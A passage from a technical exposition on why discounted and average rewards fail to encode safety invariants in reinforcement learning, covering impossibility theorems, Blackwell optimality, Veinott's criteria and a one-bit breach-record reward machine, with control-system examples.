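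Score both policies as before, with 1 unit per step until the first breach, scaled so that perfect safety scores 1. A scores 0.95 at every discount factor. B scores

(1 − γ) · [1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + …] = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With h = 0.0001, B scores 0.990 at γ = 0.99, which is higher than A's score. At γ = 0.9999, B scores 0.50, which is lower than A's. The two policies tie when (1 − γ)/γ = 19h, where 19 is the ratio of A's 95% to its 5%. Solving for γ gives 1/(1 + 19h), which is about 0.998 for this h.

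| Hazard under B (h) | Average time to B's first breach | γ above which A scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.840 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.981 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 0.998 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 steps | 0.9998 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps | 0.99998 |

At any fixed γ, B wins whenever h is below (1 − γ)/(19γ). For γ = 0.9999, that means any hazard below about 0.000005.

Many engineers would choose B too if the hazard were small enough. With hourly steps and h at one in a billion, B runs for 114,000 years on average, so accepting a 5% chance of an immediate breach to avoid that hazard looks unwise. But these engineers want X kept for a very long time rather than always, and a discounted reward can express that quite well.

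### The theorem

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward can make a fixed discount factor work in every environment. Their Theorem 1 uses a small environment with fixed states and actions but unspecified transition probabilities. For any reward and γ the designer picks, some choice of those probabilities makes a policy optimal for the reward but not for the requirement.

They prove this for the requirement of reaching a goal at least once. From the start, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. Action 2 leads to a waiting state, from which the process moves to the goal with some fixed probability at each step. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof then has four steps:

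1. Set p to 1 and let the process stay in the waiting state forever. Action 1 is now right and action 2 is wrong, so the reward must give action 1 a higher value, by some margin ε.
2. Because γ is below 1, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than half of ε.
3. Let the process leave the waiting state with a probability so tiny that it is almost certainly still waiting at step t. Action 2 now reaches the goal with certainty, but its discounted reward has hardly changed.
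4. Lower p to slightly below 1. Action 1 still has the higher value, although it now sometimes misses the goal and action 2 never does.

Alur and colleagues remark that the proof adapts easily to safety, which can be illustrated with policies A and B. If h is 0, B never breaches, so a correct reward must score B above A by some margin. If h is slightly above 0, B's chance of a breach in the first t steps is at most t·h, and discounting makes everything after step t negligible when t is large. For a small enough h, B's score therefore falls by less than the margin, so B still scores higher than A even though it is now certain to breach eventually.

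With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the margin is 0.05. The first 368 steps account for 97.5% of the possible score. If h = 0.00006, B has at least a 97.8% chance of completing those steps without a breach, so it scores at least 0.954. This estimate is crude, and B wins for h up to about 0.0005. The same reasoning applies to any reward that stays within fixed limits.

The proof also works for rewards that depend on the whole history. Until a breach happens, a plant with h = 0.00006 can produce the same history as a plant with h = 0, so using that history in the reward does not help distinguish them before the breach. The proof requires γ to be below 1, and Alur and colleagues show that the theorem does not hold for a long-run average if the reward can depend on whether a breach has already happened.

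### Choosing the reward before the dynamics

The theorem depends on the designer fixing the reward and the discount factor γ before the environment's transition probabilities are set. For every γ, there is an environment in which it is too low. Every environment can still have a γ that is high enough, just as every whole number has a larger one even though no whole number is larger than all the others.

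Reinforcement learning normally follows this order, because the designer writes the reward before the controller has learned how the plant behaves. Running trials first does not solve the problem. To choose a safe γ for A and B, the designer needs to know that h is either zero or at least some minimum. If B runs for 10,000 steps without a breach, the designer learns only that h is probably below 0.0003. h could still be zero, which would make B the right choice, or one in a billion, which would make A the right choice and require γ to exceed 0.99999998. A longer trial without a breach lowers this upper limit but still does not establish a minimum.

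A designer who already knows the dynamics can use any discount factor at all, even 0.5, by changing the reward instead. Pitis gives the recipe. Let U\*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from state s, and U\*(s, a) the utility of taking action a there and acting optimally afterward. Then the reward

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[ U\*(s′) ]

has the same optimal policy as the original preferences, for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1.

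For an invariant, U\*(s) is the highest achievable probability, starting from s, of never breaching it. While the plant is within bounds, U\*(s, a) is the expected U\* of the next state, so the recipe sets the reward to (1 − γ) times that expected value. Choosing A gives a total reward of 0.95 at any γ. Choosing B gives zero, because once the plant has started without the overhaul, it has no chance of staying safe forever.

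This is consistent with the theorem, since the reward now depends on the transition probabilities. But it has little practical use, because the designer must first know the best chance of staying safe forever from every state, which is most of what the controller was supposed to compute. Pitis adds that the recipe guarantees only that the optimal policy is correct, and may rank the other policies in the wrong order.

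### A high enough value for a known plant

If the designer keeps the simple reward of 1 per step, a high enough γ exists for each plant separately. This follows from David Blackwell's 1962 proof that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Researchers now call such a policy Blackwell-optimal.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) retells the proof. It needs only the policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many of these. The discounted value of such a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many. The ranking therefore stays the same above the largest γ at which any two policies change places. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic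 control* (2026) describes the range of discount factors as splitting into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. For A and B there are two segments, which meet at 1/(1 + 19h).

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward. If the controller earns 1 unit per step until the first breach and nothing afterward, a policy's average reward equals its probability of never breaching. Maximizing the discounted reward with a discount factor above the last crossing therefore also maximizes the probability of keeping the invariant in that plant.

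The same tradeoff arises in language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten a model's reasoning, since a correct answer is worth less the later it comes. If γ is too low, training favors faster answers at the expense of accuracy. Suppose one policy answers at once and is right 95% of the time, while another is always right but needs 1,000 steps. The accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above roughly 0.99995. The paper adopts Blackwell optimality as its standard because that criterion selects the policies with the shortest reasoning among the most accurate ones.

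Grand-Clément and Petrik show that raising γ until the optimal policy stops changing can fail to find the threshold. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, there is an environment with just two policies where the only optimal policy switches from one to the other at exactly those values. A designer who gets the same policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 may therefore get a different one at 0.9999. The designer needs what Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor, the lowest value above which the policies that are optimal for the discounted reward are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones.

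Similar thresholds appear for other requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for expressing "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often". Alur and colleagues restate two translations of such requirements into rewards. Each has a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities. They note that in practice people set one of these parameters to a large default value.

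### How near to 1

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m^(2n) · 4^n

Here n is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all the transition probabilities and rewards, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards. Policies A and B need four states (not yet started, overhauled, running without an overhaul, and breached), and with h = 0.0001, m is 10,000. The formula then gives an η below 10^−250.

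Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, do much better. They work with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to zero when γ is close to 1, and prove that any positive ρ below

1 / (4 · W · M^(n−1) · C)

is low enough. W is the largest reward after scaling the rewards to whole numbers, M is the common denominator of the probabilities, and C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding the half down. For A and B this comes to 2.5 × 10^−14, although the policies really change places at 0.0019. A discount factor at the guaranteed level implies a random deadline about 40 trillion steps away, or more than a million years at one step per second. The actual crossing corresponds to a deadline only 527 steps away.

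Much of that caution is unavoidable for a formula that has to cover every environment of a given size. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a hard case using costs, which works equally well with rewards. In an environment with n states, a controller can earn 1 unit per step by gambling, or decline and earn nothing. Each gamble has a 1 in M chance of starting a chain of accidents. If n − 2 further accidents follow in a row, each with a 1 in M chance, the controller loses 1 unit per step forever. With four states and M = 10,000, gambling has the higher discounted value until ρ falls to about 10^−12, only 40 times the guaranteed level.

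Neither formula requires the exact transition probabilities, so a designer who knows only n, W and M can compute one discount factor that works for every environment with those numbers. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because M rules out very small hazards. If every probability is a multiple of 1/10,000, for example, then h is either zero or at least 0.0001. Allamigeon and colleagues point out that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The example shows why, because 19h can be arbitrarily close to zero if h can.

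For a real plant, M is not known in advance. Allamigeon and colleagues suggest that one arises naturally when the designer estimates probabilities from recorded frequencies, but that M applies to the estimates, not to the plant. If 10,000 recorded steps contain no breach, the estimated hazard is zero, and a discount factor computed from those records may be far too low for the actual hazard.

A γ close to 1 can also slow computation severely. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), the known bounds on running time grow with 1/(1 − γ) for methods that repeatedly improve a policy, and with its cube for methods that learn from samples. Moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies that cube by a million. Designers who know the transition probabilities can avoid this growth by using linear programming, whose running time depends instead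 on how many digits it takes to write γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this property to find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time.

A learner that does not know the threshold can solve a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a method of this kind finds optimal policies for average reward in the limit, but it gives no bound on how long the learner will take to find one.

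### Discount factors that vary by state

All of this assumes the same γ at every step. Pitis argues that a constant γ is too restrictive to represent some reasonable preferences. In one example, a walker follows one of three paths along a cliff forever and may jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. The designer values the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and assigns values to routes that switch paths. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, reversing their order. No other constant γ works either.

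From seven axioms, Pitis derives a discount factor that depends on the state and the action and can exceed 1. But one of them, horizon continuity, excludes invariants. Suppose a controller follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. The axiom requires the utility of this plan to approach the utility of never switching as n grows. In the plant with h = 0, a controller that inspects for n steps and then stops inspecting is certain to breach, so its probability of keeping the invariant is 0 for every n. A controller that never stops inspecting keeps the invariant with probability 1. Since the first probability stays at 0 as n grows instead of approaching 1, no discounting of this kind can reproduce the invariant's ranking of policies.

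The impossibility theorem also holds when the discount factor varies by state, as long as every factor is below 1. With finitely many states, one of those factors is the largest, and the proof needs only that rewards after step t shrink at least as fast as that factor to the power t. Alur and colleagues also show how to replace the varying factors with the largest one, by giving each state with a lower factor an extra chance of moving to a dead end that gives no reward. In terms of the random deadline, varying the factors makes the task more likely to end in some states than in others.

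A more promising idea is to discount only at chosen steps. Alur and colleagues describe a scheme that pays 1 − γ₁ and discounts by γ₁ at steps where something good happens. At other steps it pays nothing and discounts by a milder factor γ₂. In a related scheme, γ₂ is exactly 1, so waiting does not reduce the reward at all. How much this helps depends on the requirement:

- **At least once.** If every step after reaching the goal counts as good, the payments from then on add up to 1. The score is the probability of ever reaching the goal, whatever γ₁ is and however long the wait. The theorem does not apply, because γ₂ is not below 1.
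- **Infinitely often.** Long gaps between returns to the band no longer matter. But if each return carries a hazard h of never returning again, the comparison between A and B repeats itself with returns in place of steps, and the necessary γ₁ still depends on h.
- **Always.** Every step before the first breach is a good step, so the scheme discounts by γ₁ every time. The score is the same as under ordinary discounting, and γ₁ must again exceed 1/(1 + 19h).

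For an invariant, the designer can instead subtract 1 at the first breach, give zero reward at every other step and not discount the steps before the breach. The expected total is then minus the probability of ever breaching, which is −0.05 for A and −1 for B, however small h is. But this amounts to giving up discounting, which removes the contraction that helps learning algorithms converge.

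## Why an average ignores any finite number of breaches

Averaging needs no discount factor, and it gives a breach in the thousandth year the same weight as a breach on the first day. Unfortunately, that weight is zero in both cases. Suppose a policy leads to N breaches in total, each with a penalty p. After the last breach the penalties add up to N·p and stay there, while the number of steps T keeps growing. Their contribution to the average is therefore

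N · p / T → 0 as T → ∞

and no finite p changes this. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) describes the long-run average as a regime in which "transient effects vanish". Any finite number of breaches is a transient effect.

### Three histories that tie with perfect safety

Suppose the plant recovers after each breach, p is 1,000 and nothing else earns reward. The average so far then develops as follows:

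| Breaches | After 1,000 steps | After a million steps | After a billion steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One, at step 0 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.000001 | 0 |
| Every step from 0 to 999, then none | −1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, forever | −10 | −0.02 | −0.00003 | 0 |

In the last row, the breaches never stop, but they become rarer. There are 10 in the first thousand steps, 20 in the first million and 30 in the first billion, so their frequency falls to zero. This history violates even persistence, which requires the plant to stay in its band from some point on.

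If the plant has finitely many states and the controller uses only the current state, the case in the last row cannot occur, because any state that keeps recurring does so with positive frequency. For these controllers, an average of 0 therefore guarantees persistence, but not the invariant.

A long-run average does not depend on any finite opening stretch of a history, even though a breach in that stretch is enough to violate an invariant. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* calls a requirement "prefix-independent" if cutting off the start of a history never changes whether the history satisfies it. Invariants are not prefix-independent, because cutting the first three readings from a history that opens 70, 74, 83 may turn a violation into a success. Even a prefix-independent requirement cannot always be translated into an average reward. The paper proves that if the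 requirement is to visit either of two states infinitely often, no single per-step reward has the right optimal policies under averaging for all transition probabilities.

A better per-step reward does not help, because whatever the designer adds or subtracts during a single detour does not affect the average once the plant is back where it started. The same is true of the car that must visit a petrol station exactly once.

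### Skipping always and skipping sometimes

Averaging does repair the fault that made discounting unreliable. Suppose the controller skips a fraction f of all inspections. Each skip earns 1 unit and causes one breach, so the long-run average is

ρ = f · (1 − p)

The delay L does not affect the long-run average. After T steps, at most L skips have not yet led to their breaches, so the missing penalties change the average by at most L·p/T, which goes to zero as T grows. Any habit of skipping therefore lowers the average whenever p exceeds 1. With discounted reward, a delay of 10,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 4 × 10^43 for the same result.

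But a controller that skips the first thousand inspections and none afterward has f = 0. Its average reward is 0 whether the penalty is 2 or a billion. A controller whose actions depend only on the current state can do this only if the state distinguishes the first thousand steps from later ones, as it does in many plants. For example, a start-up phase that happens only once has its own states, so the controller can skip every inspection during start-up and none later without lowering its average reward.

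### A breach that pays forever

These ties are bad enough, but an average can also strictly favor a breach. Suppose a thermal fuse slightly limits the plant's output, and the fuse melts the first time the temperature leaves the band. Without the fuse, the plant earns an extra 0.001 units per step at no further risk. If the controller overheats the plant at step 0, its average after T steps is

(−p + 0.001 · (T − 1)) / T → 0.001

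A controller that keeps the invariant gets an average reward of 0, so melting the fuse is optimal for any finite penalty and any permanent bonus, however small. With a penalty of a million and hourly steps, the plant needs about 114,000 years to offset the penalty, but those years don't affect the long-run average either.

The bonus does not have to be likely. If each overheating has only a one-in-a-million chance of melting the fuse, the best policy is still to overheat the plant again and again until the fuse melts. This takes a million breaches on average. The expected total penalty is enormous but finite, so the long-run average is still 0.001.

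Discounting handles the fuse much better. At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.001 units per step forever is worth about 0.1 units, so any larger penalty keeps the fuse intact. This holds even if the breach comes long after the decision that causes it, because the penalty and the bonus shrink by the same factor. The protection weakens as the designer raises γ to give distant breaches more weight, because the penalty must exceed 0.001·γ/(1 − γ), which is about 1,000 at γ = 0.999999.

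### When a single breach does lower the average

A single breach lowers the average if it reduces all later reward by an amount that does not fade. If the plant earns 1 unit per step while it runs and the first breach shuts it down permanently, the average drops from 1 to 0. If the breach instead leaves a bent pipe that wastes 0.001 units per step forever, the average drops by 0.001. The penalty p does not affect the average in either case. Damage that is fully repaired does not affect the average either, even if the repair takes a century.

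A designer who relies on this assumes that a breach permanently lowers later rewards, but in the fuse example it does the opposite. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* avoids the problem by modeling any state outside the limits as a trap where the system stays forever and earns 0, although the real system might drift back inside. Without the trap, a reward of 1 per safe step would average to the fraction of time spent within the limits, so a plant that overheats for one hour every year would score about 0.9999.

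With the trap, the best average again equals the best chance of never breaching, as in a plant that closes at its first breach. The proof sorts states into three groups. Viable states have an average of 1, and trapped states have an average of 0. The remaining states are within the limits but not viable. The system cannot stay among them forever, so their average is the probability that it ends up viable rather than trapped. The method needs no discount factor, whereas in a rival method that the paper discusses, the choice of discount factor affects the size of the computed safe set. The trap works because it records each breach in the model's state, even though the real plant may show no trace of it afterward.

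### Breaking ties with bias

Control engineers know the underlying problem well. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls it the "major issue" with averaging that the system's transients become irrelevant. The usual remedy is to break ties with the bias, which adds up how far each reward lies above or below the policy's own average ρ:

bias = lim (T → ∞) E[ (r(0) − ρ) + (r(1) − ρ) + … + (r(T−1) − ρ) ]

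Two policies with the same average reward may earn quite different rewards before they reach their long-run behavior, and the bias measures that difference (*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning*, 2019).

With p = 1,000, perfect safety has a bias of 0, one breach has a bias of −1,000 and a thousand bad steps have a bias of −1,000,000. A controller that skips n inspections and then stops skipping has a bias of n·(1 − p), which is negative whenever p exceeds 1, again whatever the delay. If a breach never changes the plant's later earnings, a designer who ranks policies first by average and then by bias can rule out both habitual and occasional skipping with a penalty of 2. A one-time gain of more than p would still make a breach worthwhile.

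If breaches occur at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sum falls without limit, so there is no finite bias to compare. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017) gives axioms for two criteria that can distinguish between policies with equal averages. One compares discounted values as γ approaches 1, and the other compares long-run averages of the running totals. Both rank a policy with no breaches above this one, because this one's losses keep growing.

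### Veinott's sequence of criteria

Policies can tie on bias as well. In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott defined a whole sequence of criteria, which Dewanto and Gallagher review. Write V(π) for the discounted value of policy π. A policy π\* is "n-discount optimal" if, compared with every other policy π and from every starting state,

lim (γ → 1) [ V(π\*) − V(π) ] / (1 − γ)^n ≥ 0

The sequence starts at n = −1, where the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ and so compares the two averages. At n = 0 it compares biases among policies with equal averages. Higher values of n magnify smaller and smaller differences.

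For example, let p be 1, and compare skipping one inspection with skipping none. The skip earns 1 unit now and loses 1 unit L steps later, so the policies tie on both average and bias. Skipping raises the discounted value by 1 − γ^L, and this difference divided by 1 − γ approaches L as γ approaches 1. The finer criterion with n = 1 therefore breaks the tie against the invariant, ranking the skip higher because the reward comes before the penalty.

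The next table compares each policy with one that never breaches. The penalty is 1,000 unless the table gives another value, and a dash means that an earlier column already decides the comparison.

| Policy | Average (n = −1) | Bias (n = 0) | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach, then none | Tie | Safety wins by 1,000 | – |
| A thousand bad steps, then none | Tie | Safety wins by 1,000,000 | – |
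| Breaches at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Tie | Safety wins by a margin that grows without limit | – |
| One skipped inspection, with p = 1 | Tie | Tie | Skipping wins by L |
| One breach that melts the fuse | The breach wins by 0.001 | – | – |

No criterion in the sequence can reverse the last row. Dewanto and Gallagher give an expansion, due to David Blackwell, that shows why:

V = average / (1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ → 1

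For the policy that melts the fuse, the discounted return is 0.001/(1 − γ) − (p + 0.001). The penalty p appears only in the second term, the bias. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit and eventually exceeds any finite p.

A policy can satisfy a later criterion only if it satisfies all the earlier ones. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure as a component-wise comparison that starts with the highest average. The bias therefore matters only among policies with the highest average, and none of those spares the fuse. Veinott showed that in a plant with N states, the criterion with n = N is equivalent to Blackwell optimality, so a Blackwell-optimal policy melts the fuse too.

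### Dictatorships of the present and the future

Economists face the same choice between two faulty criteria when they rank futures with infinitely many generations. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) names both faults. Each generation has a utility between 0 and 1, and a criterion ranks infinite streams of these utilities. A criterion is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a generation after which no change to the utilities can affect that ranking. It is a "dictatorship of the future" if no change to the utilities of finitely many generations can affect a strict ranking.

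Every discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, because all utilities after some generation are together worth less than the difference between the two streams. A long-run average is a dictatorship of the future. Chichilnisky's two axioms forbid both dictatorships. She also requires the criterion to compare any two streams and to rise whenever one generation becomes better off. Under some regularity conditions, she proves that every criterion meeting these demands has the form

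W = λ(0)·u(0) + λ(1)·u(1) + λ(2)·u(2) + … + φ

where u(t) is the utility of generation t and the weights λ(t) are positive with a finite total. The last term, φ, depends only on the very long run. If the utilities settle down to a limit, φ is proportional to it.

Her example is a forest that dies out unless people limit their cutting in the early periods. For any discount factor, if the limits must last long enough and the extinction would come late enough, the discounted sum is highest when people let the forest die. With enough weight on φ, the best plan is to save it. The equivalent for the plant is a breach that closes it for good, which would lower even a plain average.

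A breach from which the plant recovers does not change φ. Let u(t) be 1 if X holds at step t and 0 if it does not. A single breach at step T then lowers W by λ(T). Since the weights have a finite total, λ(T) must approach 0 as T grows. With weights of 0.01 × 0.99^t, which add up to 1, a breach at step 1,000 lowers W by 0.0000004 and a breach at step 10,000 lowers it by about 2 × 10^−46. Other weights only change how quickly the loss shrinks, so any criterion of this form barely penalizes a single breach in the distant but finite future. Asheim makes the same objection in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences*, where one axiom protects the present and the other protects the infinite future, but neither protects generations in the finite future.

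Asheim adds that this gap can leave a problem with no best solution, which also happens in the plant. With a penalty of 1,000, a delay of 1,000 steps and weights of 0.99^t, each extra skip raises the discounted part of W, because its breach is so far away. The term φ stays at 0 if the controller eventually stops skipping, but becomes negative if it never stops. Skipping n + 1 times is therefore always better than skipping n times, but skipping forever is worse than stopping late enough. *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource* (Figuieres and Tidball, 2012) likewise reports that, for renewable resources with a constant discount factor, no plan maximizes Chichilnisky's criterion.

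*What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) states that, in a model of this kind, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls toward zero over time. Weights of 1/(1 + t)² have this property, and they give the plant a best policy, which is to skip the first 32 inspections and none afterward. Under this policy, the plant overheats at steps 1,000 to 1,031.

Asheim also describes an alternative criterion, developed with Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden. If the present generation is worse off than the future, the criterion weighs the two as discounting does. If the present is better off, only the future counts. With utilities of 1 and 0 and a discount factor γ, a history with a single breach scores γ however late the breach comes, and a history with N breaches scores γ^N. Applied to the plant's rewards, this criterion ranks inspecting above a single skip for any positive penalty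 and any delay. A penalty of 1 is also enough to protect the fuse. But the criterion is neither a discounted sum nor an average of rewards, so an algorithm built to maximize one of those cannot use it without modification.

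## Letting the reward remember the first breach

Averaging overlooks breaches that become rare enough. Penalizing each breach has another fault, because the total penalty depends on how many breaches there are, whereas an invariant depends only on whether there are any. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of a breach that lasts a single step, and another has a 10% chance of a breach that lasts 100 steps. The first spends 0.5 steps in breach on average and the second spends 10, so the first has the lower expected total penalty, whatever the size of p. But the second is much better at keeping the invariant, since it has a 90% chance of no breach, compared with 50% for the first.

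Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning counts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses what it calls the standard constraint, a limit on the expected total cost of a run, and notes that this does not guarantee that every single run stays under the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a limit is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of any breach. It can imply one, though, because a history with a breach contains at least one:

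P(at least one breach) ≤ expected number of breaches

Keeping the expected number of steps in breach below 0.01 guarantees at least a 99% chance of no breach. But it also rules out a policy with a 0.5% chance of a 100-step breach, even though that policy is more likely to avoid a breach than one with a 0.9% chance of a single-step breach. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that directly limiting the probability of a breach allows a better tradeoff between performance and safety.

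Researchers count the steps within bounds because standard algorithms need a sum of per-step terms. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) finds no straightforward way for a learner to optimize the probability of never breaching, so it uses the expected share of steps within bounds instead. A 99% chance of never breaching implies a share of at least 99%, but the reverse is false, since a plant that overheats every hundredth step also has a 99% share. The paper closes this gap for a chosen horizon by requiring a higher share. By the inequality above, a share of 99.999999% is enough to guarantee a 99% chance of no breach over a million steps, but no share below 100% is enough for an infinite run.

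### One bit of memory

A sum of per-step rewards can express whether any step breached X if each reward can depend on earlier breaches. One extra bit in the state, the breach record, makes this possible. It is 0 until the first breach and 1 from then on. The controller receives a reward of 1 at every step while the record is 0, and nothing afterwards. The average reward of any policy then equals its probability of keeping X forever.

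To see why, let τ be the step of the first breach, or infinity if there is none. The expected reward at step t is the probability that no breach has happened by then, P(τ > t), so the average is

ρ = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · [ P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + … + P(τ > T−1) ]

These probabilities never increase as t grows and are never below 0, so they approach a limit. That limit is P(τ = ∞), because a history keeps X forever exactly when it keeps X up to every t. For any given tolerance, only finitely many terms differ from the limit by more than that tolerance, and their effect on the average vanishes as more terms are included. The average therefore approaches P(τ = ∞) too.

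*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this proof. It covers every policy, including those that choose actions at random or depend on the whole history.

Policies A and B from the comparison of discount factors show the effect. A orders the overhaul, with its 5% risk of an immediate breach, and B runs without it at a hazard of 0.0001 per step. With the breach record, their expected averages develop as follows:

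| Steps so far | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 0.950 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.950 | 0.010 |
| In the limit | 0.950 | 0 |

A smaller hazard would delay B's decline but would not change the limit, so A ranks above B for every hazard above zero. No fixed discount factor guarantees that ranking for every such hazard, even with the record of the first breach.

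The record also protects the thermal fuse, which limits the plant's output until the first breach melts it. Melting the fuse still gains 0.001 units on every later step, but it now also loses 1 unit on each of those steps.

### The same reward for every plant

Alur and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 2. They describe the reward with a "reward machine", a small automaton that follows the run and whose state helps determine the reward. An invariant needs a machine with two states, "no breach yet" and "breached". The machine reads only the label for whether X holds, so the designer can use the same machine for every plant, whatever its states, actions and transition probabilities.

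This reward meets all four requirements for an encoding because each policy's average reward equals its probability of keeping the invariant. Its optimal policies maximize that probability, and it ranks all other policies by the same probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best probability. The designer does not need to know the dynamics.

Unlike a discounted reward, this average can jump, as the invariant requires. In a plant with h = 0, it drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the controller has any chance of skipping each inspection. Such jumps also make the best policy sensitive to tiny errors in the model.

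This is still a per-step reward if the state is enlarged to include the record. It isn't one on the plant's original states, because the same transition can earn 1 unit before the first breach and nothing after it. Alur and colleagues call this enlargement a product construction. It at most doubles the number of states, and a designer can build it without knowing the transition probabilities, because a thermometer is enough to update the record.

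Omidi and colleagues note that the extra bit is necessary only if the plant can continue after a breach. Even then, some optimal policy depends only on the original state, because the bit is always 0 until the first breach and all actions earn the same reward afterward. Sutton's reward hypothesis requires only a single number at each step, which the machine provides. Using the bit does mean giving up the narrower idea that this number can depend on the plant's physical condition alone.

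### Computing the best chance

When the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program can find the best achievable average. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* sets one up after turning every state outside the bounds into a trap. The program chooses two numbers for each state, v(s) and w(s), and makes the sum of all the v(s) as small as possible while satisfying two conditions for every state s and action a:

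v(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

v(s) + w(s) ≥ r(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · w(s′)

Here r(s) is 1 within bounds and 0 outside, and the sums run over all next states s′. The resulting v(s) is the highest achievable probability of never breaching the bounds when starting from s.

The first condition requires v(s) to be at least the average chance that follows any action. Setting every v(s) to 0 would satisfy it, so the program also needs the second. In a safe state whose only action leads back to itself, the second condition becomes v + w ≥ 1 + w, so v must be at least 1, and minimizing makes it exactly 1. In a trap, the second condition gives v ≥ 0, and minimizing makes v 0. The program therefore gives a unique answer without discounting.

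The paper tests the program on two standard control problems. In the double integrator, a controller pushes an object along a line and must keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at or below 3, despite random disturbances. In the inverted pendulum, it must keep a rod within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of upright and limit how fast the rod turns. The paper divides each problem into a grid of more than 25,000 states with 81 actions, and estimates the transition probabilities from 100 simulated disturbances for each state and action.

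The paper compares the program with the rival method whose safe set depends on the discount factor. The program's result agreed with that method's undiscounted result, which the paper treats as the exact solution. The program's computing time grew much more slowly with the number of states.

The program also shows how much accepting some risk enlarges the set of acceptable states. Lowering the required chance of safety from 100% to about 40% nearly doubled the set for the pendulum but barely enlarged it for the double integrator.

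Omidi and colleagues repeated the pendulum comparison and found that discounting counted some unsafe states as safe. With discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per step, the discounted method's safe set extended slightly beyond the true one, and at 0.97 the excess was larger. Every policy has some chance of a breach from each of the extra states. These results hold for the grid model, and the researchers warn that they do not automatically carry over to the continuous pendulum.

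### Staying safe on the way to a goal

A plant usually has to do more than stay within bounds. Omidi and colleagues study controllers that must reach a goal while keeping the probability of ever breaching those bounds below a limit. Ávila and Junca had already expressed such problems with average rewards in *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018). Omidi and colleagues show that the policies Ávila and Junca construct, which depend only on the current state, can perform far worse than the best policy.

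In its example, the controller can wait safely or make an attempt. Each attempt has a 10% chance of either reaching the goal or causing a breach, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose that 80% of these outcomes are successes and 20% are breaches, and that the designer allows a 16% chance of a breach.

A policy without memory that makes an attempt with any positive probability will keep making attempts until one reaches the goal or causes a breach. Its chance of a breach is 20%, which exceeds the limit. The only such policy within the limit waits forever and never reaches the goal. A better policy makes one random choice at the start and remembers it. With probability 0.8 it keeps making attempts until one reaches the goal or causes a breach, and otherwise it waits forever. It breaches with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and reaches the goal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the paper,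 changing the numbers brings the difference between the two kinds of policy in the probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as desired.

The better policy has to remember the result of the draw, which takes another bit of memory in the policy rather than the reward. For a bare invariant, the policy does not need this memory, since the paper proves that a policy based on the current state alone can achieve the best chance of never breaching.

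The paper also simulates a ship that heads for a port through a river with gusty wind. Hitting an island or leaving the river counts as a breach, and the ship can anchor safely in one patch of shallow water. The best policy gives these outcomes:

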